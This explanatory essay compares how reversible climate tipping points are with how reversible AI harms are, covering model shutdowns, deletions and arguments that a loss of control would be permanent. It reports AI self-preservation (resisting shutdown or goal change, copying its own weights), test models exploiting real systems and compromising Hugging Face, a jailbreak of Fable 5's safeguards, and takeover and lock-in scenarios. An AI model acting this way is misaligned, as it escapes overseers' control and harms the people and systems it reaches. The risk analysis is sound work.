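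A different ice-sheet model gives a similar pattern but at different temperatures. In *Highlighting processes underlying the stability and hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Swierczek-Jereczek, Alvarez-Solas and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature only when the ice had almost stopped changing. Each collapse could then finish at one temperature, whereas steady warming would have spread it over a range. They found 12 separate collapses that each raised the sea by more than half a metre, nine of them in East Antarctica's basins. They also think the hysteresis may be larger than earlier work suggested. In their model, the Wilkes basin didn't collapse until 5.9 °C, while PIK describes it as increasingly at risk from 2 °C.

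In both models, Antarctica has several thresholds and lost ice is hard to regain, but the thresholds for East Antarctica could be wrong by several degrees. Both experiments also used warming much slower than real warming. *The impact of Earth structure on Antarctic ice sheet tipping thresholds* (Wullenweber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) found that faster warming can trigger abrupt losses at lower temperatures, particularly where the Earth beneath the ice is stiffer. Thresholds from very slow experiments may therefore be too high.

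### Eight ice ages

Past climates can be used to test what happens when only West Antarctica loses its ice sheet. In *Antarctic Ice Sheet tipping in the last 800,000 years*, Chandler, Langebroek and colleagues (2025) simulated Antarctica through eight cycles of ice ages and warmer periods. They then took snapshots of the ice from these runs and held the climate constant to see what state each would settle into.

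In simulations, West Antarctica's ice collapsed if the deep water around it stayed between 0 and 0.25 °C warmer than today, raising sea level by more than 4 metres. The ice came back only after the water cooled to between 1.25 and 1.5 °C below today's temperature, and regrowth typically took over 10,000 years. East Antarctica kept nearly all its ice, so the hysteresis doesn't depend on starting from a bare continent. Garbe and colleagues assumed that the water around Antarctica changes by 0.7 °C for every degree of global change. At that ratio, regrowing West Antarctica's ice would take about 2 °C of global cooling from today, which would leave the world colder than it was before industrialisation.

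Garbe's team and Chandler's team used versions of the same model and share several members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were independent. Chandler and colleagues also chose settings that made Antarctica lose enough ice to raise sea level by several metres in the last warm period, about 125,000 years ago, so the simulated collapse in that period is not independent evidence. The physical evidence is mixed. Octopus DNA suggests that West Antarctica did collapse then, but salt in an ice core suggests that the nearby Ronne Ice Shelf survived.

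Stokes and colleagues compare these simulations with ancient sea levels and satellite measurements. In the last warm period, the world was 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and the sea was probably several metres higher. They conclude that even 1.2 °C of warming, if it lasts, is likely to cause several metres of sea-level rise over the coming centuries. They suggest that the safe limit for warming is about 1 °C or lower, but call this a hypothesis because few researchers have simulated ice sheets in a climate cooler than today's.

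The last warm period is an imperfect guide to the future because changes in the Earth's orbit helped cause it, and the Arctic was then 4 to 8 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Arctic temperatures matter more to Greenland than the global average does. But the Arctic has warmed nearly four times as fast as the world as a whole since 1979. Estimates of the thresholds have also tended to fall as research has improved, and the best estimate for Greenland has dropped from 3.1 °C to 1.5 °C.

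### Committed loss and realised loss

Statements that part of West Antarctica is "already committed" to collapse are easy to misread. They mean that the ice will be lost if the temperature stays where it is. The loss is realised once the ice has gone, which can be centuries or millennia after it became committed.

A commitment in this sense depends on the temperature staying high. Stokes and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the retreat of West Antarctica's grounding lines is not yet irreversible, but will eventually become so if today's climate persists, raising sea level by 2.7 to 3.5 metres over millennia. Today's climate, or a warmer one, will persist for decades after emissions stop unless people deliberately cool the planet.

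Actual ice loss looks small for a long time. Stokes and colleagues review one set of simulations in which the climate stays as it was in 2020. Antarctica adds 5 centimetres to sea level by 2100, 20 centimetres by 2200, 75 centimetres by 2300 and 1.34 metres by 2500. These figures may be too high, because the model includes the collapse of ice cliffs, which is disputed. Another model gives about a metre by 3000. In simulations by Chandler and colleagues, the West Antarctic ice sheet could stay largely in place for up to 2,000 years after the ocean crossed the threshold.

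Higher emissions cause the ice to be lost sooner. ICCI's *Today's Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025) reports simulations in which very high emissions lead to as much as 6 metres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2300, while reaching net zero well before 2100 prevents much of the loss. The scenarios differ little before 2100, so it would be hard to tell from sea level alone which one was occurring. Stokes and colleagues warn that scientists may not recognise that the ice has crossed a threshold until the collapse is well under way.

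The date and size of ice-sheet loss are hard to predict because few models accurately reproduce the rapid losses of recent decades. For Antarctica over several centuries, the choice of ice-sheet model affects projections more than any other source of uncertainty. There is less doubt that ice sheets regrow slowly. Stokes and colleagues estimate that regrowth takes tens of thousands of years, compared with centuries to millennia for retreat. On a planning horizon of a thousand years, a full collapse would therefore be irreversible by the IPCC's 2021 test, even if the temperature recovered completely.

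### Surviving a short overshoot

Because ice responds slowly, the temperature can exceed a threshold for a while without causing a collapse. The simplest equation for a system near a tipping point shows why:

dx/dt = ε + x²

Here x measures how far the ice has moved towards collapse, and ε is how far the temperature is above the threshold, both in suitable units. When ε is negative, the ice can rest at x = −√(−ε). When ε is positive, it has no resting point and x keeps rising, slowly at first. This slow stretch lasts about π/√ε. The ice returns to rest if the temperature falls back below the threshold soon enough, but making ε four times as large halves the time available.

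Real ice sheets are more complicated, partly because they affect other systems. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends this kind of rule to pairs of systems, such as the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. One system can push the other over its threshold, so a limit calculated for each system alone may be too high.

Greenland is the most hopeful case. In two independent ice-sheet models, the threshold for its abrupt loss is 1.7 °C and 2.3 °C of global warming respectively. In both, even a peak above 6 °C in 2100 leads to less than a metre of long-term sea-level rise from Greenland if the temperature is back to 1.5 °C by 2200. If it takes 1,000 years to return to about 0.5 °C, sea level rises by up to 1.25 metres before the ice recovers. If the return takes 5,000 years or more, Greenland can lose all its ice first, raising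 sea level by 7 metres.

Greenland also partly contradicts the claim that lost ice does not regrow. At about 0.5 °C of warming, the ice in both models regrows after a large loss, though this can take tens of thousands of years. In one model, it always returns to the size it would have had at that temperature without the overshoot. In the other, it does not fully recover after a long and severe overshoot if the temperature settles in a band of about half a degree below the threshold. Hysteresis in Greenland may therefore be weaker than in West Antarctica, or confined to a narrow range of temperatures.

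West Antarctica's ice sheet may also have survived briefly passing its threshold. In the simulations by Chandler and colleagues, the ocean crossed the threshold during a warm period roughly 200,000 years ago, but not for long enough to trigger a collapse. In two of their three model versions, today's ice sheet is also past the threshold but perhaps still recoverable. In the third, the ocean would cross the threshold within the next few decades.

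Cooling seems to help West Antarctica less than Greenland. Li (2026) found in *Stability and reversibility of ice sheets in climate overshoot scenarios* that removing more carbon dioxide than people emit substantially reduces Greenland's losses but is less effective at slowing West Antarctica's retreat. Pearson (2026) describes in *Intense Ocean Warming, Even If Temporary, Could Trigger Major Antarctic Ice Loss* an experiment in which researchers imposed extreme warming on the seas around Antarctica and then removed it. The water could cool within a few decades, but 14 major ice streams, the fast-flowing channels that drain the ice sheet, kept retreating for centuries.

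Smith and colleagues also found that changes in the north reverse more simply than those in the south. Their evidence on Antarctica's ice is weaker, because the West Antarctic glaciers in their model are already retreating at the start and keep retreating even in a pre-industrial climate. Klose and Winkelmann (2026), in *Future Antarctic ice loss under climate overshoot trajectories*, found that the damage to Antarctica grows with the size and length of the overshoot and depends strongly on the temperature at which the world settles.

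Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* recommends bringing warming below 1.5 °C before 2100 and below 1 °C in the longer run. Natural cooling after net zero would probably be too slow to meet the 2100 deadline unless warming peaked only slightly above 1.5 °C.

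## The view that AI can be undone because models can be switched off and deleted

Some people think AI is easier to undo than climate change because an AI model cannot run unless someone supplies it with computers and electricity. Climate change can continue without further human action, since carbon dioxide traps heat for centuries after it is emitted and an ice sheet can keep retreating after the air above it has cooled.

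Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at a press event in Paris in June 2023 that AI would "run on a data center somewhere with an off switch" (Fortune, 2023). He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, made a narrower claim in September 2026. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes him as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks that doing the same globally would be almost impossible.

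President Trump expressed this view when he said people will "always have something to stop them", giving the example of a robot he didn't like. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) replies that powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so there is no single machine to unplug.

Some researchers worry about irreversible climate change but not about runaway AI. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation of imminent artificial general intelligence baseless. They also discuss a July 2026 incident in which models that OpenAI was testing exploited flaws in real software outside the test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it removed many safeguards and left the models running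 for weeks with inadequate supervision. If they are right, OpenAI could presumably have stopped the models much earlier. That would support the claim that models can be switched off, but weaken the assumption that operators will do so in time.

The switch-off argument depends on how models run rather than on doubts about how capable AI will become, so AI's rapid improvement doesn't by itself weaken the argument.

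### Why a model stops when its computers stop

A file of weights on a disk has no effect until chips run it. If the operator stops the chips halfway through an answer, the answer ends there.

The same is true of an agent, a system that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. An ordinary program sends the model a request, performs whatever action the answer specifies, and sends back the result with a new request. If the model is closed, every request goes to the developer's service, so the developer can halt the agent between steps by refusing the next request, even if the program runs on a customer's computer.

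Ordinary use doesn't usually change the weights either. When a chatbot appears to remember a user, the operator has normally stored text about earlier conversations and supplies it with each request. After a year of use, the model is still the same file. An operator who dislikes a new version can load an exact copy of the old one, whereas nobody can restore an ice sheet this precisely. Engineers can confirm that they have the right file by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, from it, which will almost certainly differ if even one number has changed.

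In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

If human repair counts, recovering from a faulty model can take a day, while carbon dioxide left to itself takes many centuries to leave the air. The argument is strongest here because an operator who has the old file and controls the computers can restore the earlier version without understanding what went wrong inside the model.

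### How Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026

The fullest test so far of switching off a leading model involved Anthropic. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government learned of the researchers' findings and sent Anthropic an order on June 12.

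The order used export-control law, which normally governs what companies may sell abroad. As the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

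Anthropic suspended access to the models within hours of the US government's order. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the outage tracker IsDown (2026) lists Anthropic's notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm (00:50 UTC). Customers could also reach the models through Amazon's cloud service, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions", as Amazon's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) states. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) reports that by 11:04 pm the office-software company Notion had disabled Fable 5 in its own product and said that agents set up to use it would run on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that the order didn't cover.

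Restoring the models mostly required the government's permission. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension, without Anthropic having to train it again.

The restored service was not quite the same, however. An operator can restore a model's weights exactly and still change the systems around them, and Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

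### What users lost

For 19 days, the public lost access to the most capable model that Anthropic had made generally available. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, sued the government. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company described Fable 5 in its complaint as "integral to building and operating its platform". Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so an order that spared Americans would still have affected the company.

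Legion also argued that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had a reason to use strong words, because a company that wants a court to suspend an order has to show irreparable harm. Anthropic's other models also remained available throughout. Still, the argument is sound in principle, because switching a model back on does not give users back the weeks they spent without it, and a rival that relied on another developer's model lost nothing.

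The suspension also interrupted safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access.

The case is good evidence that models can be switched off quickly, but weaker evidence that switching them off is easy. The models had been out for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on them. Anthropic also complied the same day, although it disagreed with the order and the legal basis was new. Mayer Brown notes that under three earlier official opinions, remote use of software did not count as an export. A less cooperative company might have gone to court before switching anything off.

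### Retirement is usually not deletion

Developers routinely withdraw older models, and users sometimes object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and some described losing a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was still hundreds of thousands of people, and some protested again.

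The first withdrawal was easy to reverse, as the switch-off argument predicts. But switching off an AI system undoes it only if the withdrawal lasts, and this one was hard to maintain because users wanted the model back and the company still had it.

Anthropic has made it easier to bring old models back. In November 2025, it committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value that users and researchers place on particular models and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. Anthropic committed to storing the models, but not to keeping them available to users. The commitment also lasts only as long as the company, which may be much less time than carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere.

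Real deletion is rarer, and the clearest examples come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In 2021, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models built with users' photos. The FTC had accused Everalbum of misleading people about its use of facial recognition and of keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

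These orders are meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should never have had. To achieve that, the company has to delete the model as well as the data, because the model keeps what it learned from them. This works if the company destroys every copy, but a regulator can't easily check, since a copy on a forgotten disk looks like any other file and emits nothing an outsider could measure.

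### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting every copy of a model prevents anyone from using it again, but does not reverse harm it has already caused. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its shops to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged many customers. Staff followed some of them, searched them or publicly accused them of theft. In 2023, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. The order protected future customers but did not undo the humiliation of earlier ones.

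A model's outputs also outlast it. Text stays on websites, and computer code can keep running for years in a bank or a hospital after the model that wrote it is gone. If the code has a hidden flaw, attackers can exploit it whether or not the model still exists. Although a model's weights have no effect by themselves, some of its outputs continue to have effects after it is deleted, as carbon dioxide does after it is emitted.

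Code that remains after a model is deleted only partly resembles carbon dioxide that remains after a power station closes. The carbon dioxide mixes with all the rest in the atmosphere, whereas people can find and replace faulty code piece by piece if they know which model wrote it. But organisations don't always record which code came from a model, and without records the search could cost more than anyone would pay, which would make the change practically irreversible.

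Deleting a model also has no effect on models that other developers have distilled from it. Published research remains too, so another developer with enough money and chips can build a similar model.

The June withdrawal of Fable 5 is an example. According to Anthropic, older models and models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is correct, switching off Fable 5 did not eliminate the ability that had prompted the order.

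Deletion is also harder to reverse than switching off. If nobody has a backup, the exact file is gone for good, because training starts from random numbers and a second run would normally produce different weights even with the same data. Whether the new model counts as a recovery depends on what people wanted back. If it wrote code equally well, it would satisfy most businesses, but not someone who misses GPT-4o or a researcher trying to find out why one particular model misbehaved.

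The developer of a dangerous model may want its loss to be permanent. A stored copy lets the developer correct a mistaken withdrawal, but it also lets a thief, or a later manager with different views, run the model again. It is therefore hard to have both benefits that supporters of this view claim for AI, because keeping the weights makes a shutdown easy to reverse, and destroying them makes it harder for anyone to bring the model back.

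### When the argument holds

The argument works only if one party or a few cooperating parties hold all copies of the weights. In June, Anthropic could switch off its own service, and Amazon would do as Anthropic asked. If strangers had held copies of the weights, the suspension would not have affected those copies.

The operator must also be willing to shut the system down. Vermeer doubts that operators usually will be, and told Hall that "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and helps its competitors. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that people would have to decide when to use the switch, perhaps before they had all the information. In June, the government made that decision for Anthropic. The argument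 also assumes that the AI system does not prevent the shutdown.

Finally, users have to be able to do without the model. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a forced shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. Notion coped easily in June because it could move its agents to another model the same night. If an order had covered every capable model, Notion and its customers would have had to do the agents' work themselves or leave it undone.

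## The view that losing control of AI would be permanent

Anyone who plans to switch off an AI system assumes that the system won't prevent it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubt that this assumption will hold as AI becomes more capable. They think people might get only one chance, because a system powerful enough to escape human control could also stop people from regaining it.

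If they are right, AI's worst outcome is harder to reverse than climate damage. People in a world that is 3 °C warmer and has lost much of its polar ice can still build sea walls, move cities and take carbon dioxide out of the air. After a loss of control of AI, there may be nobody left who can repair the damage.

### Endurable and terminal harm

Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes "endurable" risks from "terminal" ones. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it, whereas a terminal one kills or permanently cripples them. His example of an endurable global risk is the thinning of the ozone layer.

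Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people wouldn't rebuild. By that test, humanity could probably endure even a climate disaster bad enough to end industrial society, though it would be horrible to live through. Bostrom contrasts such a disaster with an "irremediably" flawed future, which nobody could feasibly put right later.

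Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could be a world without people, a world that never regains civilisation, or a dystopia with no way out. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe within a century at about one in six. He estimated the risk from AI that doesn't share human goals at about one in ten, and the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he judged that the climate risk was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and better science made extreme warming look less likely.

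Ord's numbers can't show that a loss of control would be permanent, because he is estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, which is permanent by definition. If people overthrew an AI system after fifty years and rebuilt, the episode would not count as one. An argument for permanence has to explain what would prevent people from regaining control.

### How a system could keep power

The usual explanation starts from the fact that a system can achieve very little after someone turns it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is "dead", so a capable enough version has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or want power. It also has a reason to prevent people from changing its goal, since with a new goal it would no longer fetch the coffee. Bostrom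 concludes that people would get only one chance to give such a system the right aims, according to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of his book on the subject.

Some mathematical models support this reasoning. In these models, most possible goals would lead a sufficiently capable system to avoid human control. But some of the main models rely on the false assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. Researchers also can't yet observe directly whether a real AI model has goals in the required sense.

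To stay in power, an AI system would need the means as well as the motive. It could copy itself to other computers, so that destroying one copy would achieve little, and it wouldn't age. If it controlled weapons, money or communications, it could also stop people from organising against it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) describes a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. A singleton could be a human government and needn't be bad. But if people wanted to remove one, its ability to prevent threats would make its rule an absorbing state, meaning one that can't be left once entered.

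Yampolskiy thinks that people can't guarantee control over a system much more intelligent than they are. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract his reasoning from a podcast interview. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, while the system kept modifying itself. He argues that a company can recover from a computer security failure, but that there is no second chance after an existential failure.

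The long-run risk depends heavily on whether people can regain control after losing it. Suppose they have a 1% chance of losing control in any year. If they also have a 10% chance of regaining it in each later year, they are without control about 9% of the time in the long run. If they can never regain it, the chance that they have lost it reaches 63% after a century and keeps rising towards 100%.

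The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues contrast with Yampolskiy's, Yann LeCun expects engineers to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go. If the risk fell fast enough, people might keep control indefinitely, even though losing it once would be fatal.

### How AI could make a political order last

People could also lose control to a regime whose AI does exactly what the rulers want. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could let an institution pursue fixed values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They use "lock-in" to mean that most of the futures that were once possible no longer have a realistic chance of happening, which is a much stronger condition than costly habits and investments.

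They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and consider whether it would remove what brought down earlier regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rulers die and their successors want different things, but AI systems don't age. Ageing may matter less than it seems, since an analysis they cite found that the average dictator would last only four years longer without it. Coups often succeed because soldiers and officials change sides, and a regime that had replaced them with obedient machines wouldn't face that danger.

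New ideas have also changed established institutions, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. To resist such change, an institution needs a precise record of its original values. Written texts are poor records, since nobody can ask the Bible's authors about a technology they never imagined. But an institution could store an AI system that had learned its founders' views in detail, and consult it about each new case.

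Copying protects the record from decay. If each copy of a number has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Copies in different places also protect against fires and earthquakes.

It is harder to stop the values of AI systems from changing as the systems learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could restart the original version for important decisions, have other copies supervise the ones that have learned most, and put difficult questions to a vote. If it still feared change, it could ban philosophical inquiry or stop technological progress. It could also afford to have an AI system watch every person. By one rough estimate, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall.

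They are fairly confident that an institution could preserve its values and hold off rivals, but less sure that it could prevent all drift. They claim only that such an order is feasible, not likely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper, adds other routes to a lasting order, such as the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. Its author thinks these are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but isn't very confident that they will happen.

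The argument supports a permanent dictatorship better than a permanent loss of control to AI itself, because it requires people to know how to make AI pursue the goals they intend. Without that knowledge, Finnveden and colleagues expect "misaligned" systems, whose goals conflict with human intentions, to end up ruling, but don't discuss whether that rule would be stable. A system that took over without knowing how to control its successors might lose power to them, though this wouldn't give control back to people.

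Ord defines lock-in by whether important features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on who is trying to change them. An AI ruler, for example, might be able to hand back power easily, just as a dictator could resign, but the loss of control would still be irreversible for the people.

### Extremely costly or impossible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines loss of control more broadly than Bostrom's argument requires. Its definition covers cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

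If regaining control of AI is extremely difficult but possible, people might have to shut down most of the internet for months and replace millions of computers to do it. If it is impossible, the loss is an absorbing state, meaning one that cannot be left. Evidence that recovery is difficult is not evidence that it is impossible. For example, if a system survived a month of attempts to delete it, that would show that recovery can be difficult, but not that attempts in the second month would also fail.

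Bengio and colleagues list abilities that a system would need to escape human control, such as hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and defeating attempts to regain control. The last ability, which includes self-copying, matters most for keeping power. In one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they often lost track of long tasks.

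That assessment dates from February 2026 and is probably partly out of date, because these abilities were improving fast. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of time AI agents can work on their own had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

It would be harder for an AI system to stay in power forever than to escape human control once. It might escape through one overlooked flaw, but to stay in power it would have to defeat every later attempt to remove it. Those who think the loss of control would be permanent reply that the system could use its first successes to gain more computers and money, which would make each later attempt less likely to succeed.

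### What permanence adds to the cost

A simple model with two states, harmed and recovered, shows when it matters whether a loss is permanent or only very long-lasting. Suppose a harm causes a loss of D each year until people recover, and they have the same chance r of recovering each year. Economists usually give future losses less weight than present ones, using a discount rate d.

After t years, the chance that the harm continues is e^(−rt), and a loss at that time counts for e^(−dt) of its full size. Adding up D × e^(−(d+r)t) over all future years gives:

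Expected present cost = D/(d + r)

| Average time to recovery | d = 2% | d = 0.1% | d = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (r = 10%) | 8.3D | 9.9D | 10.0D |
| 1,000 years (r = 0.1%) | 47.6D | 500D | 909D |
| Never (r = 0) | 50D | 1,000D | 10,000D |

At a discount rate of 2%, a permanent harm is only 5% worse than one that lasts a thousand years on average. A loss a thousand years from now counts for about two billionths of its full size, so it hardly matters whether the harm is still going on by then. At 0.1%, the permanent harm is twice as bad, and at 0.01% it is eleven times as bad. In general, a permanent harm is 1 + r/d times as bad as one that people recover from at rate r, where d is the discount rate.

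A permanent harm is much worse than one that lasts a thousand years only to someone who gives the distant future a lot of weight, as Bostrom does. He assumes that the value of a life doesn't depend on when someone lives it, which means a discount rate of zero. He also supposes that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, or at least 10^16 lives. On these assumptions, a harm that lasted for all of that time would be a million times as bad as one that lasted for a thousand years.

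Someone who discounts at 2% could still fear a loss of control more than climate change, but the reason would be its greater annual damage rather than its duration. The table holds D fixed, although human extinction would have a far larger D than a lost ice shelf.

The model can also combine the two halves of the Safety Report's definition. Suppose that after a loss of control, people have a 99% chance of recovering, in ten years on average, and a 1% chance of never recovering. At a discount rate of 2%, the 1% chance of permanence raises the expected damage only from 8.3D to 8.75D. At 0.1%, it doubles the expected damage from 9.9D to 19.8D. People who care about the distant future therefore have reason to worry about permanence even if they think it very unlikely.

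Assuming a constant chance of recovery may be too optimistic for AI. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime needn't be perfectly stable at the start, because it could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. People would eventually recover if the yearly chance stayed at 10%, but if it started there and halved every decade, there would be about a 24% chance that they never recovered.

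### Why the loss might not last

A loss of control could be partial or local. An AI system might seize one company's data centres or one country's power grid while everyone else still had working computers, engineers and armies. Outsiders could then intervene, as the Allies did in Germany. Supporters of the permanence view reply that software crosses borders more easily than armies do, so a local loss could become global before outsiders could organise. Whether it spread would depend on how quickly outsiders noticed and whether they could disconnect their own systems.

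Several AI systems might also check one another. LeCun expects new breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to gain a lasting advantage. He thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block unwanted email. This argument is a good reply to the scenario in which one system suddenly outclasses all others. It is weaker if the systems share a flaw because developers trained them in similar ways, or if the balance of power among AI systems excludes people.

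The lasting regime that Finnveden and colleagues describe also depends on AI systems that supervise and test one another. If that supervision works well, people could use it to keep control in the first place. Otherwise, the regime would be less durable than Finnveden and colleagues suggest.

AI also depends on hardware that people maintain. Chips fail, and making new ones takes specialised factories, very pure materials and a steady supply of electricity. A system that killed or alienated the people who do this work would stop running within years, so its rule would not be permanent. But this objection holds only until machines can do the work themselves, and Finnveden and colleagues assume that they can. Even before then, a system might keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them. People could use the system's dependence on them as leverage, but only if they knew they needed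 to and could act together.

Computer viruses are a more reassuring precedent. They have spread almost irreversibly for decades without collapsing the internet. Conficker, which began infecting Windows computers in 2008, was still turning up on machines more than ten years later. In the two-state model, r was close to zero but D was small. An AI system that escaped onto stray computers might become a similar nuisance. The comparison fails if the system can invent new attacks when people block the old ones, because an ordinary virus keeps using the methods its author gave it.

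Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that any social order lasts for ever. He notes that a civilisation's pattern of stagnation or repeated collapse is more likely to have broken the more time passes. Supporters of the permanence view have to explain why AI rule would be an exception, and their best answers are error correction and surveillance. Even so, "permanent" may be too strong a word for what they can show. A regime that lasted ten thousand years would be permanent for everyone now alive, but the enormous numbers in Bostrom's argument depend on a much longer period.

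### Species that do not come back

Climate change also has absorbing states. One is extinction, which restoring a species' habitat cannot reverse. The Bramble Cay melomys was a small brown rodent that lived only on a low island between Australia and New Guinea. Rising seas and storms repeatedly flooded the island and killed most of its plants. Nobody has seen the animal since 2009, and Australia declared it extinct in 2019. It is probably the first mammal that human-caused climate change has driven to extinction.

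In its 2022 assessment of climate impacts, the IPCC estimated that 3–14% of the land species it assessed would probably face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5 °C of warming, and 3–29% at 3 °C. Warming can drive a species extinct centuries before natural processes remove the carbon dioxide that caused it, so the loss can become permanent while the warming is still reversible.

Both AI and climate change could therefore cause permanent losses. Those from climate change are close to certain and have probably begun, while a permanent loss of control of AI is hypothetical. A better version of the argument is that the losses differ in what they prevent people from doing afterward. After the melomys died out, Australians could still protect other species, whereas after a permanent loss of control, people could protect only what the AI system allowed them to.

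That reply is most convincing to people who care mainly about humanity's future. Someone who values each species for its own sake might consider losing thousands of species forever worse than a few centuries of bad government from which people later recovered.

### How far experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

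*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%, but that no estimate is widely accepted. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. It also notes that most experts who warn of an existential threat don't claim that it is very probable.

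None of these figures is an estimate of how likely people are to regain control after losing it. People might recover from a nuclear war, so the survey covers disasters that need not be permanent. Coxon's figure covers only extinction, so it leaves out both a lasting dictatorship and an AI escape that people reverse.

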